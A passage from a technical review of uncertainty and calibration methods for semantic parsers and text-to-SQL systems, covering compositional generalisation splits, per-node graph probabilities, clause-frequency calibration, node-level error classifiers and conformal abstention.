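These results do not establish that new templates caused the poor detection. T5-large was almost equally accurate on unseen templates (69.0%) and EHRSQL (68.7%), so the error rate cannot explain the gap in detection between them. But the kinds of errors differed. Somov and Tutubalina found that the Gaussian mixture detected unanswerable questions more readily than wrong queries for answerable ones, and PAUQ's test questions are answerable.

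Unanswerable questions probably make up most of T5-large's errors on EHRSQL. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that they account for 20% to 33% of the benchmark's evaluation splits. Suppose the share was 20% and T5-large wrote a query for every unanswerable question. Those queries would then account for 200 of its 313 errors per 1,000 questions. If the rule caught all 200, it needed to catch only 21 of the 113 wrong queries to answerable questions, or 18%, to reach the published recall. By the same calculation, T5-3B's rule must have caught at least 74% of its wrong queries to answerable questions, which agrees with the paper's remark that T5-3B's uncertainty revealed those errors too.

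EHRSQL's unanswerable questions are also unusually easy to spot. Song and colleagues traced them to about 16 short templates with a median length of 17 characters, while the answerable ones came from about 100 templates that were full questions. A simple classifier using only the question's words identified the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 95.5%. GPT-4o-mini's average token entropy did no better, at 94.7%. The same entropy score had an AUROC of only 56.5% for telling right answers from wrong ones.

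Flawed questions that resemble ordinary ones are much harder to detect. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,800 valid questions or their database descriptions to introduce a flaw, such as a missing condition or a column that does not exist, and tested 16 recent language models on them. Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49% of the flaws. When the prompt warned that a question might contain an error, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 71% and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the valid questions. When the prompt asserted that every question was flawed, one version of Qwen3.5 wrote SQL for fewer than 1% of the valid ones. The benchmark tests what models write, not their uncertainty scores, but it suggests that EHRSQL makes unanswerable questions look easier to detect than they are.

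Somov and Tutubalina did not include a random split of PAUQ, which would have been a better control than EHRSQL. It would have had the same databases and style of question as the template split, and no unanswerable questions, so a drop in detection from the random split to the template split would be due mainly to the new templates.

### Calibration and query complexity

The researchers also tested whether the scores could serve as probabilities that a query is right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A right query counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They first rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, then tried two corrections fitted on the known part of the test data. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the scores, and isotonic regression fits a step function that only rises or only falls.

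The last column is a baseline calculated from the published accuracies. It is the Brier score of a system that gives every query in a condition the same probability, equal to the parser's accuracy in that condition. All figures are averages over the four conditions.

| Parser | Rescaled only | Platt | Isotonic | Always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.211 |
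| T5-3B | 0.170 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.202 |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.199 | 0.215 |
| Llama 3, all weights | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4 with DAIL-SQL | 0.239 | 0.160 | 0.152 | 0.193 |

After correction, T5's entropy cut the baseline Brier score by nearly half. For the LoRA version of Llama 3, entropy added very little to knowing the parser's overall accuracy. T5-large and the LoRA version were about equally accurate on templates and EHRSQL, so accuracy did not predict this difference. The corrected probabilities matched actual accuracy well on EHRSQL but not on the three PAUQ conditions, even though the corrections had been fitted on the same kind of shift. Averaging over the four conditions hides this.

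Somov and Tutubalina expected wrong queries to be easier to catch when they were longer or had more tables and columns. They plotted the Gaussian mixture's error probability for T5's wrong queries against both quantities and saw no clear relationship in any condition. This is a little surprising for maximum entropy, because a longer query has more steps at which entropy could be high. They judged the relationship by eye. They also plotted only wrong queries, so length may still affect how often the rule rejects correct ones. They did not report whether the parsers ended their queries too early, as the transformer did on SCAN's length split.

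### Tests from 2026

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on PAUQ's template or length splits with a newer parser. In the closest later test, Song and colleagues split EHRSQL so that training, calibration and test questions shared no template. The language models had not been trained on those questions, so the split tested only how well the classifiers monitoring the models handled new templates. These classifiers took the model's reasoning, its SQL and the database's responses as input. On new templates, they separated GPT-4o-mini's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 78.7%, compared with 56.5% for entropy. Classifiers trained to detect errors can therefore work on new templates, at least within one database.

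Models trained to detect errors in SQL queries work less well on new databases. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) trained several models to judge queries from BIRD, a difficult text-to-SQL benchmark. The models detected errors with an AUROC of 77% to 80% on familiar databases but only 66% to 67% on unfamiliar ones. That is no better than GPT-4o-mini's average log-probability, which reached 66.9% without any extra training.

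Richardson also measured detection separately for different kinds of query, using agreement among eight sampled queries as the confidence score. Queries with a nested subquery were among the hardest, with 28% accuracy, but their errors were the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 80.4%. For queries that had to remove duplicates, the AUROC was 58.4%. So complex structure does not always make errors harder to detect, although the nested-subquery results come from only 50 questions and nobody knows which structures were new to GPT-4o-mini.

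Label errors affect all of these results. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, had two SQL experts judge two parsers' answers on a variant of Spider. The usual check, which compares query results on one database, agreed with the experts on only 74% to 80% of answers, and so did a stricter check using several databases. PAUQ's corrections should help, but how much is unknown. If one label in ten were wrong at random, a perfect detector on a test set with 31% errors would appear to have a recall of 80%, and 10% of its rejections would look mistaken. Noise of that size could explain part of the poor result on unseen templates, but not an FDR of 46%.

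A newer benchmark could separate the effects that the 2025 study mixed together. In *Know Your Context Bank*, Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) started from 1,501 example queries and generated test questions in which roughly a quarter, a half or three quarters of the query's logic was new. They measured only accuracy. Giving Gemini-3.8-Flash three similar examples raised its accuracy by 22.2 points on reworded versions of known questions, but by only 3.0 points when three quarters of the logic was new. They also chose questions that kept accuracy without examples between 76% and 78% at each level of novelty. If an uncertainty score were tested on these questions without examples, the parser's error rate would stay nearly constant, so a change in detection could not result only from a change in the error rate.

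## Uncertainty for each node and edge of a meaning graph

A single score for a whole query does not show which part of it is doubtful. In *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification*, Lin, Liu and Shang (2022) estimated a probability for every part of a neural parser's output. Where the probability was low, they relied more on a second parser that follows hand-written rules. The combination had about 35% less error than either parser alone. Parts with low probability were often wrong, even in text unlike the training data. But they tested different kinds of text and rare constructions, so their results are only indirect evidence about new combinations of common parts.

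### Two parsers for English sentences

Both parsers produce graphs defined by the English Resource Grammar, a hand-written grammar of English. The nodes are word meanings and grammatical elements, and the edges connect predicates to their arguments. Slightly simplified, the graph for "You shipped the wrong item" looks like this when written as text:

`( _ship_v_cause :ARG1 ( pron ) :ARG2 ( _item_n_of :BV-of ( _the_q ) :ARG1-of ( _wrong_a_with ) ) )`

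The verb's ARG1 is the pronoun "you" and its ARG2 is the item. The nodes for "the" and "wrong" attach to the item. No database can run this graph, but a sequence-to-sequence parser generates it token by token, as it would a query.

The neural parser was T5, fine-tuned on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. The rule-based parser, ACE, applies the grammar directly and returns nothing if it finds no valid analysis. *Towards Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Graph Semantic Parsing via Uncertainty* (2022), by the same three researchers, had compared the two parsers earlier that year using SMATCH, which looks for the best alignment between two graphs and computes an F1 score from the parts that match. On Wall Street Journal test sentences, T5 scored 96.54 and ACE 90.94, excluding the little over 1% of sentences that ACE failed to parse.

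T5's lead disappeared on some rare constructions. Third arguments, such as "me" in "You sent me the camcorder", had a frequency of only 1.94% in the training set. T5 got 83.1% of the third arguments of basic verbs right, and ACE got 85.6%. On compounds such as "pilot union", T5 was far ahead, with 90.5% against 80.6%. A system that could detect where T5 was weak could therefore do better by using ACE only in those cases.

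### From token probabilities to node probabilities

T5's decoder bases each token's probability on all the text it has already written. In the example, it writes `_item_n_of` after both the verb and the pronoun, so the token's probability depends on both. In the graph, however, the item's parent is the verb, and the pronoun is on a separate branch. If the decoder had represented "you" differently, the item's probability might have changed, but its place in the graph would not have.

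To measure confidence in a part of the graph, we need the probability of a node or edge v given only its parents pa(v) and the sentence x. The probability of the whole graph G is then a product over its parts:

P(G | x) = product over v in G of p(v | pa(v), x)

The Graph Autoregressive Process (GAP) estimates these factors from several candidate outputs. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs at each step instead of one, supplies the five best candidates g₁ to g₅. If cₖ is the text that precedes v in candidate k, the estimate is:

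p(v | pa(v), x) ≈ Σₖ πₖ · p(v | pa(v), cₖ, x)

πₖ = P(gₖ | x)^(1/t) / Σⱼ P(gⱼ | x)^(1/t)

The weight πₖ is larger for more probable candidates, and the temperature t controls how much larger. Lin, Liu and Shang set t to 0.1. If v does not occur in a candidate, that candidate contributes zero.

Suppose there are only three candidates for "You shipped the wrong item". Candidates A and B both contain `_item_n_of` but represent "you" differently, while C uses another node for "item".

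| Candidate | Probability of the whole graph | Probability of `_item_n_of` | Weight if t = 1 | Weight if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.417 | 0.741 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.258 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 (absent) | 0.208 | 0.001 |

With t = 0.1, the estimate is 0.741 × 0.90 + 0.258 × 0.60 = 0.82, compared with 0.60 at t = 1. Setting t to 0.1 raises each graph's probability to the tenth power, so a candidate half as probable as the best one has about a thousandth of its weight. The estimate will therefore often be close to the token probability in the best candidate, and the other candidates matter mainly when they are nearly as probable.

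A part can also be wrong despite a high value, because the value is conditional on the part's parent. If T5 predicts the wrong verb, it may still give high values to that verb's arguments.

### Accuracy where T5 is unsure

Lin, Liu and Shang sorted the predicted parts into groups by T5's estimated probability and plotted both parsers' accuracy on text outside the training domain. In the groups with the lowest probabilities, T5 was right less than half the time, while ACE was right more than 90% of the time.

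ACE has an advantage in this comparison. Annotators made the reference graphs largely by choosing among analyses that the English Resource Grammar produced, so ACE can usually produce the correct graph. ACE's accuracy is still useful to anyone who wants these graphs, but a hand-written parser for another task might do much worse.

The plot also leaves out the many predictions whose log-probability was above −0.00001 (a probability above about 0.99999). This makes the uncertain groups easier to see, but it hides how many of T5's near-certain predictions were wrong.

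For example, suppose T5 is almost certain of 95 parts out of 100 and gets two of them wrong, and on average half of the other five are wrong. A detector based on local probability would miss the two errors among the near-certain parts, almost half of the total, even though T5 is right about 98% of those parts. These numbers are invented, and the real share of missed errors could be much higher or lower.

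*Beyond Logprobs* (2026), which covers extracting fields from business documents, provides a more recent example of confident errors. In its account, a model that faithfully copies misread text gives a wrong value high probability because nothing in the generated text is uncertain. The proposed system therefore also checks image quality and whether two differently structured extractions agree. Comparing ACE's graph with T5's could similarly expose some of T5's confident errors, but only if the comparison includes the parts where T5's confidence is high.

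### Shifting weight to ACE

The rule for combining the parsers gives each node or edge its own balance between them. If H(v) is minus the natural logarithm of T5's estimated probability for v, the weight on T5 is:

α(v) = 1 / (1 + e^((H(v) − b) / T)), with b = 0.25 and T = 0.1

The score for v is α(v) times T5's log-probability, plus (1 − α(v)) times a log-probability based on ACE's graph. This second log-probability is higher for parts in that graph. The table shows the weights this formula gives.

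| T5's probability for the part | Weight on T5 | Weight on ACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.78 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 26% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 99% |

The weighting between T5 and ACE changes quickly when T5's confidence is around 0.78. When T5 gives a part a probability of 0.5, the decision depends almost entirely on ACE, which makes sense if T5 is wrong about half of such parts. ACE keeps about 8% of the weight even when T5 is certain, so a confident T5 error can remain in the graph only if T5's weighted preference for it exceeds ACE's contribution.

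The researchers' earlier system chose among T5's five best graphs using one weight for the whole sentence. It gave more weight to similarity with ACE's graph when T5's top two candidates had similar probabilities. (The printed formula has the sign reversed and would give ACE more weight when T5's lead was large, but the description makes the intention clear.) This method raised SMATCH on the Wall Street Journal from 96.54 to 97.01, or to 96.70 when entropy replaced the gap between the top two candidates. The researchers suspect entropy did worse because shorter outputs tend to have higher probability and lower SMATCH, which resembles the problem with shortened programs on SCAN.

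For comparison, they also tried returning the output of the rule-based parser, ACE, whenever there was one and T5's otherwise, as Shaw and colleagues had done with their grammar. This scored only 91.30, so the combination needs a way to decide when to trust ACE.

A sentence-level system, which chooses one parse for the whole sentence, can't take one part from ACE and another from T5. If every candidate from T5 has a mistake, the system must accept one of the mistakes. On third arguments of basic verbs, the sentence-level system raised accuracy from T5's 83.1% to 84.6%, which is three more correct cases out of 195.

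On rare constructions, the version with separate weights for nodes and edges outperformed T5 by 14 percentage points in key categories. Lin, Liu and Shang tested it on eight collections of text, one from the Wall Street Journal and seven from other domains. Overall, it reduced the SMATCH error by 35.26% compared with T5 and by 35.60% compared with ACE. A reduction of this size would raise a parser's score from 90 to about 93.5.

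The two reductions are nearly the same, so T5 and ACE must have had nearly the same overall error. T5 was well ahead on the Wall Street Journal, so it must have lost that lead on the other collections. The two parsers are good candidates for combining because both are fairly accurate and they make different mistakes. Combining them with a fixed weight might also give some of the gain, so the 35% does not measure how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

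Large language models have not made ACE unnecessary for this format. In *Scoring Both Directions*, Dan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 to produce a related meaning representation from the same grammar, without training them on the task. Their F1 scores were 57.2 and 65.5, compared with 91.0 for ACE, and they exactly matched the reference on about 1% of sentences. T5 was fine-tuned, so these results don't show that a newer model would do worse than T5 after similar training.

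### Calibration of parts and human review

The 2022 experiment used the probabilities to choose between parsers. *On Compositional Uncertainty Quantification for Seq2seq Graph Parsing* (Lin, Phan and colleagues, 2023) examined how closely such probabilities match actual accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a parser gives a group of predictions 90% confidence but only 70% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

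ECE computed on whole outputs counts a graph with one wrong edge the same as a graph that is wrong throughout. If each of 30 parts had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole graph would be right only 74% of the time. Lin, Phan and colleagues introduced compositional ECE (CECE), which applies the same calculation to nodes and edges. They found that CECE reflected shifts between training and test data better than whole-sequence ECE across three tasks and ten domains.

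They also tested the uncertainty estimates in a setting where the parser could send a limited number of subgraphs, small connected pieces of its output, to a person for correction. Choosing the most uncertain pieces reduced error by 30% on average compared with choosing at random. The average error was only 0.33 higher than with an ideal choice that used the correct answers. The comparison with random choice is better evidence for the uncertainty estimates than the gain from adding ACE, because both ways of choosing involved the same amount of human help. The results also suggest that confident errors were not a large obstacle when people reviewed this many pieces, though they could matter more if people had time to check many more.

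### Finding examples for uncertain parts

*Retrieval-Augmented Parsing for Complex Graphs by Exploiting Structure and Uncertainty* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes SUGAR, a method that uses uncertainty about individual parts of a graph to choose worked examples for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 first writes a graph after seeing examples whose sentences resemble the input, and GAP estimates the probability of each part. For each of up to three uncertain parts, SUGAR finds an example whose graph contains a piece similar to that part and the more probable parts around it. It then prompts GPT-3.5 to correct the graph using these examples. SUGAR repeats this until every part has a high enough probability or it reaches a limit.

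For "You send me the wrong camcorder", the model wrote `generic_entity` where the camcorder should be and gave it a probability of 0.43. One nearby edge had a probability of 0.32. The other 13 parts each had a probability of at least 0.85. The two low-probability parts account for 87% of the total NLL, but the average NLL corresponds to a fairly reassuring probability of 0.86 per part.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues tested the method on customer emails and on SMCalFlow, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. On SMCalFlow, an older version of GPT-3.5 got 27.0% of graphs exactly right with eight examples chosen by shared words. With SUGAR, it got 43.3% right after one round of correction, using the same total number of examples, and 53.5% after three. GPT-4 with eight ordinary examples got 33.2%.

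These gains come from structural matching as well as uncertainty, and no version of SUGAR looked up examples for randomly chosen parts. There is more direct evidence that uncertainty helps from a test with another retrieval method, in which the researchers added a rule that stopped corrections once the model was confident. On the customer emails, SMATCH after three rounds was 67.7 with the rule and 61.6 without it. Without the rule, the model tended to keep changing graphs that were already right.

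GPT-3.5's more probable parts were generally more accurate, but the probabilities could be far from the actual accuracy. On SMCalFlow, CECE was about 0.26 with examples chosen by similarity and 0.37 with random examples. On the customer emails, it was about 0.16 with similar examples and 0.20 with random ones. SUGAR also worked poorly when it began with random examples, and Lin, Yuan and colleagues suspect the worse calibration was the cause. That would be a problem for detecting new combinations, because the parser may have no closely matching examples for them.

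In one of their plots for SMCalFlow, ten of the twelve confidence groups have probabilities of 0.97 or higher. The plot covers a different model and dataset from the T5 experiment, but it shows that near-certain predictions can make up most of a parser's output.

### New combinations and missing candidates

A change of domain brings new words, spellings and styles along with new arrangements. With "camcorder", for example, the difficulty may simply be an unusual noun. A rare construction has already occurred in training, though not often. The MCD splits keep the frequency of the parts similar while changing how they combine, but none of these studies did this. We therefore can't tell from their results how much T5's local probability falls because of a new combination alone.

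Bogin and colleagues found that many errors begin at structures absent from training, and a local score could show low confidence there. But the decoder may instead give a familiar structure high probability, and having only a few candidates makes this substitution harder to detect. Suppose the correct node is `river`, but all five candidates contain `city`, each with a probability of 0.95. GAP then gives `city` 0.95 and `river` zero, although the decoder may have given `river` almost all of the remaining 0.05. On Wall Street Journal sentences, Lin, Liu and Shang often found better graphs for rare constructions among T5's lower-ranked candidates, so the candidates at least included the right part. For a combination that never occurred in training, the right part may be missing from all five, and the estimate can't distinguish an alternative that ranked just below them from one that the parser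 gave almost no probability.

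## Calibration of parsers and confidence in parts of an SQL query

A system that withholds doubtful programs needs to know how often the parser is right at each level of confidence. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) found that confidence matched accuracy well for parsers of dialogue requests but badly for SQL parsers. Researchers have since tried to improve confidence estimates for SQL by rescaling probabilities and by looking at individual clauses and symbols. They tested the methods below on new databases at most, and never on query structures held out of training, so the results are only indirect evidence about new combinations.

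### Dialogue parsers and SQL parsers

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used four datasets. SMCalFlow and TreeDST pair requests to a digital assistant with programs, and each has more than 100,000 training examples. Spider and CoSQL have fewer than 8,000 each. CoSQL is conversational and uses the same databases as Spider. They fine-tuned T5 and BART models on all four datasets. On SMCalFlow, they also prompted Codegen, a family of code models with up to 16 billion parameters, with the five training examples most similar to each request.

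The parser's confidence at each step was the highest probability it gave to any token in its vocabulary, and calibration was measured with expected calibration error (ECE). At every step the parser received the correct program up to that point, so one mistake couldn't cause others. T5-small's ECE was 1.27 percentage points on SMCalFlow and 7.64 on Spider. All the SQL parsers were substantially overconfident. The prompted Codegen models had a higher ECE on SMCalFlow than the fine-tuned parsers.

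The smaller SQL datasets explain little of the gap. When the researchers trained T5-small on only 7,794 SMCalFlow examples, the number available for Spider, its ECE rose only to 2.40. Another possible cause is that Spider's test databases are absent from training, while the assistant's functions stay the same. The study had no SQL parser trained and tested on the same databases, so it can't separate the effect of SQL from that of new databases. Scoring also contributes, because an exact text comparison rejects a correct query that uses single quotes instead of double ones. Comparing query results instead reduced T5-base's overconfidence on Spider but didn't eliminate it.

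A whole program's confidence can be computed as either the lowest or the mean of its token probabilities. On SMCalFlow, T5-large's expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.29 points with the lowest and 18.01 with the mean.

On the dialogue data, low confidence was a useful warning of errors. The researchers put a request in a "hard" set if any of three parsers had confidence below a threshold (0.86 for SMCalFlow). About 40% of SMCalFlow's test requests were in this set. T5-large parsed 60% of them correctly, compared with 96% of the rest, so the hard set contained about 88% of T5-large's errors.

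On Spider, confidence did not fall enough when questions became harder. T5-large's ECE was about twice as high on queries labelled "extra hard" as on easy ones. The researchers also trained a small language model on each dataset's questions and used its perplexity, which is high for text the model predicts poorly, to measure how unusual each test question was. As perplexity rose, accuracy and confidence fell together on SMCalFlow, but on Spider accuracy fell slightly while confidence rose.

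The Spider result suggests that unfamiliar questions do not always lower a parser's confidence. It is weak evidence about compositional shift, though, because both rare words and rare arrangements of words raise perplexity. The comparison also averaged over groups of questions with similar confidence, so it does not show how well confidence would identify individual unusual questions.

### Good averages and rare combinations

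A parser can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident on new combinations, if these are rare. Suppose it gives a confidence of 90% to every program it writes for 1,000 questions:

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Parsed correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 950 | 90% | 879 | 92.5% |
| New combinations | 50 | 90% | 21 | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

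The parser's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. But its confidence is 48 percentage points too high on new combinations and slightly too low on familiar ones, and these errors cancel out in the average.

The gap would be easy to miss even without the cancellation. A group that makes up a share r of the questions and is overconfident by g points can add at most r × g points to the ECE. A gap of 50 points on 2% of the questions adds at most one point, which is small compared with T5-large's ECE of 8.29 points on SMCalFlow programs.

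Rescaling the confidence doesn't help in this example. Platt scaling and isotonic regression turn each raw score into one corrected score, so two programs that start at 90% always get the same corrected score. A system needs some other signal to identify the new combinations.

### Token probabilities and self-checking prompts

One possible confidence score is the probability a model gives to "correct" when a prompt asks whether its query is correct. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) compared this self-check with rescaled token probabilities, combined across the query, on 31 databases from Spider and BIRD. The table shows AUROC, as a percentage, for separating right queries from wrong ones.

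| Confidence score | Llama 8B, Spider | Llama 8B, BIRD | Llama 70B, Spider | Llama 70B, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 78.5 | 74.6 | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| Lowest token probability | 68.9 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Mean token probability | 62.0 | 71.7 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Self-check | 48.9 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 79.6 |

With the smaller Llama model, the self-check did no better than guessing on Spider, and the product of probabilities did much better. With the larger model, the self-check did about as well as the product on Spider and better on BIRD. The product also did better than the lowest probability, which Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme preferred, probably in part because the product falls as a query gets longer.

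An OpenAI model and CodeS, a model specialized in SQL, wrote the queries, and the Llama models only scored them afterwards, so these scores are not quite a parser's own uncertainty. The results show that a second model's probabilities can reveal errors, which is useful when the parser's probabilities are not available.

Calibration also transferred imperfectly between databases. Ramachandran and Sarawagi accepted only queries with a rescaled confidence above 0.9. On Spider, this accepted 57% of the correct queries when they fitted the rescaling on questions about the same database, and 41% when they fitted it on other databases. On BIRD, the shares were 9% and 3%. The queries accepted after fitting on other databases were somewhat more accurate, so the effect was mostly to leave more questions unanswered. For individual Spider databases, the AUROC of Llama 70B's product score ranged from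 55.5% to 92.7%. Ramachandran and Sarawagi did not hold out query structures, so it is unknown whether confidence would transfer better or worse to new structures.

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, also found self-checks weaker than other signals on a related task, in which models answer questions directly from a table without writing SQL. On the harder of two benchmarks, methods that asked a model to judge its own answer had AUROCs of roughly 42% to 77%. Methods that measured agreement between repeated answers, or between answers to the same table in different file formats, reached 78% to 86%. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, likewise found that agreement worked best for models whose probabilities are unavailable. For models whose probabilities are available,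 scores that take SQL syntax into account did better. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes one such score, which gives less weight to formatting and aliases and more to joins and conditions.

### Sub-clause frequencies

Agreement can also be measured clause by clause, which shows where in a query the model is uncertain. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the parser generate 20 queries for each question, ten by beam search and ten by nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones. The most probable of the 20 queries becomes the answer.

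A program then divides each query into nine kinds of clause: DISTINCT, SELECT, FROM, ON, WHERE, GROUP BY, HAVING, ORDER BY and LIMIT. The frequency of a clause is the share of sampled queries in which that clause matches the answer's exactly. A clause missing from both the sampled query and the answer counts as a match. In one example, T5-3B selected a shipment number where the question required an invoice number, and the faulty SELECT clause had a frequency of only 0.15.

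SQL can join two queries with operators such as UNION, so the method computes nine frequencies for each half and one for the operator. It adds the product of these 19 numbers as a twentieth signal. Beam search and nucleus sampling each have their own set of 20, and the log-probability of the whole query brings the total to 41. A logistic formula with one weight per signal turns them into a probability that the query is right:

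P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w₄₁s₄₁))

Liu, Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on about 1,000 questions with known answers. With only one signal, the formula would be ordinary Platt scaling. The table gives ECE in percentage points and, in percent, the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Parser and dataset | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | ECE, with clauses | AUROC, raw or Platt | AUROC, with clauses |
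|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, Spider | 16.3 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spider | 41.6 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 17.2 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.1 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD | 23.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error but could not change the ranking, so its AUROC is the same as for the raw probabilities. The clause frequencies improved both calibration and ranking. Ranking improved moderately, by 4 to 6 points, and this required 20 queries per question.

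For "Find the receipt numbers where both Cake and Cookie were bought", T5-3B matched customer numbers to product numbers, which are unrelated. Platt scaling gave the query a 61% chance of being right, and adding the clause frequencies reduced this to about 15%. This was the largest drop among T5-3B's wrong queries, so the example is a best case for adding clause frequencies.

T5-3B was also well calibrated on average but less so at some difficulty levels. With clause frequencies, its ECE on Spider was 2.6 points overall, but 7.5 on easy queries and 13.5 on extra-hard ones. This is not a general rule, since Llama's ECE on the extra-hard queries was only 3.5. The extra-hard group has about 340 queries, and ECE tends to be higher in small groups.

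Spider tests T5-3B on unseen databases. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test unseen query structures, where the method could have trouble. One reason is that the samples may all contain the same mistake. If a parser replaces an unfamiliar structure with a familiar one in all 20 queries, every clause has a frequency of 1, including the wrong ones.

The method also counts clauses separately. Suppose half the samples select column A with condition P, and the other half select column B with condition Q. If the answer is A with P, each of its clauses has a frequency of 0.5. The frequencies would be the same if the samples were spread evenly over all four pairings, but only a quarter of the samples would then match the complete answer. The 20 signals from each sampling method cannot distinguish these cases, so they lose some of the evidence about which clauses belong together.

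### Errors in single parts of a query

Hasson and Guo (2025), in *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, estimated an error probability for every node in a query's syntax tree, down to single column names and numbers. They labeled each node as right or wrong in queries from OmniSQL-7B, a model specialized in SQL, then trained a classifier on the labeled nodes.

Their algorithm compares the generated query's tree with the reference query's tree from the top down. If two subtrees have the same meaning, it marks every node in the generated subtree as correct. For example, it treats `a > b` and `b < a` as equal, and it ignores differences in the temporary names a query gives its tables. If two subtrees differ, it marks the generated subtree's top node as wrong and compares their children. It then changes containers such as SELECT, WHERE and the equals sign to correct if the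 only errors are below them. Finally, it marks as correct any node that matches a node anywhere in the reference. If the generated query has `WHERE a = 1` and the reference has `WHERE a = 2`, only the `1` stays marked as wrong.

These rules work well when the parser gets a name or number wrong, but less well when it puts the right ones in the wrong places. Suppose the reference selects column `a` where `b = 1`, and the parser selects `b` where `a = 1`. Both columns and the number occur somewhere in the reference, and the algorithm doesn't mark the nodes that contain them as wrong. Every node would therefore appear to count as right under the published rules, although the query answers a different question. A missing clause gets no label, because it has no node to label. The parsers that Keysers and colleagues tested on CFQ often left out clauses.

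The classifier combines many small decision trees and uses 72 features of each node. They include:

- the node's type, its depth in the tree and the type of its parent
- whether a table or column exists in the database, and whether its name could refer to several tables
- the number of letters that separate an invalid name from the nearest valid one
- whether the two sides of a comparison have compatible data types
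- common mistakes, such as mixing a total with an ungrouped column

None of the published feature groups uses the question. The classifier can flag a column that doesn't exist, but it can't directly detect that a valid query is about cities when the user asked about rivers. This seriously limits its use on new combinations, because parsers often replace them with familiar, valid programs.

Hasson and Guo tested the classifier on BIRD under three conditions. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for finding wrong nodes. The last two columns use the same three test databases, but the training queries come either from BIRD's other databases or from 453 databases in a synthetic dataset.

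| Nodes | Familiar databases | New databases, trained on BIRD | New databases, trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.5 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Column references | 56.9 | 45.5 | 51.7 |
| Numbers and text values | 69.6 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Table references | 48.3 | 52.6 | 52.8 |

The mean log-probability of a node's tokens scored about 49% in all three conditions, no better than guessing. In the English meaning graphs, however, T5's low local probabilities often marked errors. Hasson and Guo do not explain why log-probabilities did so badly here.

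The classifier scores much better overall than on columns and tables, partly because some types of node are wrong more often than others. The published error rates range from 5% for table references to 10% for numbers and text values, and imply about 24% for the node types not listed separately. A detector using only these rates would score about 65% on familiar databases. The classifier scores 76.5%, but on new databases it has little ability to identify which column or table is wrong. The experiment did not separate new query structures from familiar ones.

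### Abstention with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal abstention uses a set of questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold that keeps wrong answers below a fixed rate. In September 2026, Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested it on 508 reworded Spider questions with four models specialized in SQL. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system ran them, grouped those with the same result and answered with a query from the largest group. Its confidence score was the share of usable queries in that group.

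The system chooses the lowest threshold that meets a condition. If it would answer k of the n calibration questions wrongly at that threshold, and the permitted rate is α, the condition is:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 254 calibration questions and α = 10%, the system may answer at most 24 of them wrongly. The method then guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets and test questions. Abstentions don't count as errors, so this rate is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones. If the system answers half of all questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, one in five of its answers is wrong.

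The guarantee depends on correct labels. The table shows the share of all questions that received a wrong answer when the researchers set the threshold using the benchmark's single database. It compares three kinds of label for the two models that the SQL experts judged: results on that one database, results on a stricter test suite with dozens of versions of each database, and the experts' verdicts.

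| Model | Single database | Test suite | SQL experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

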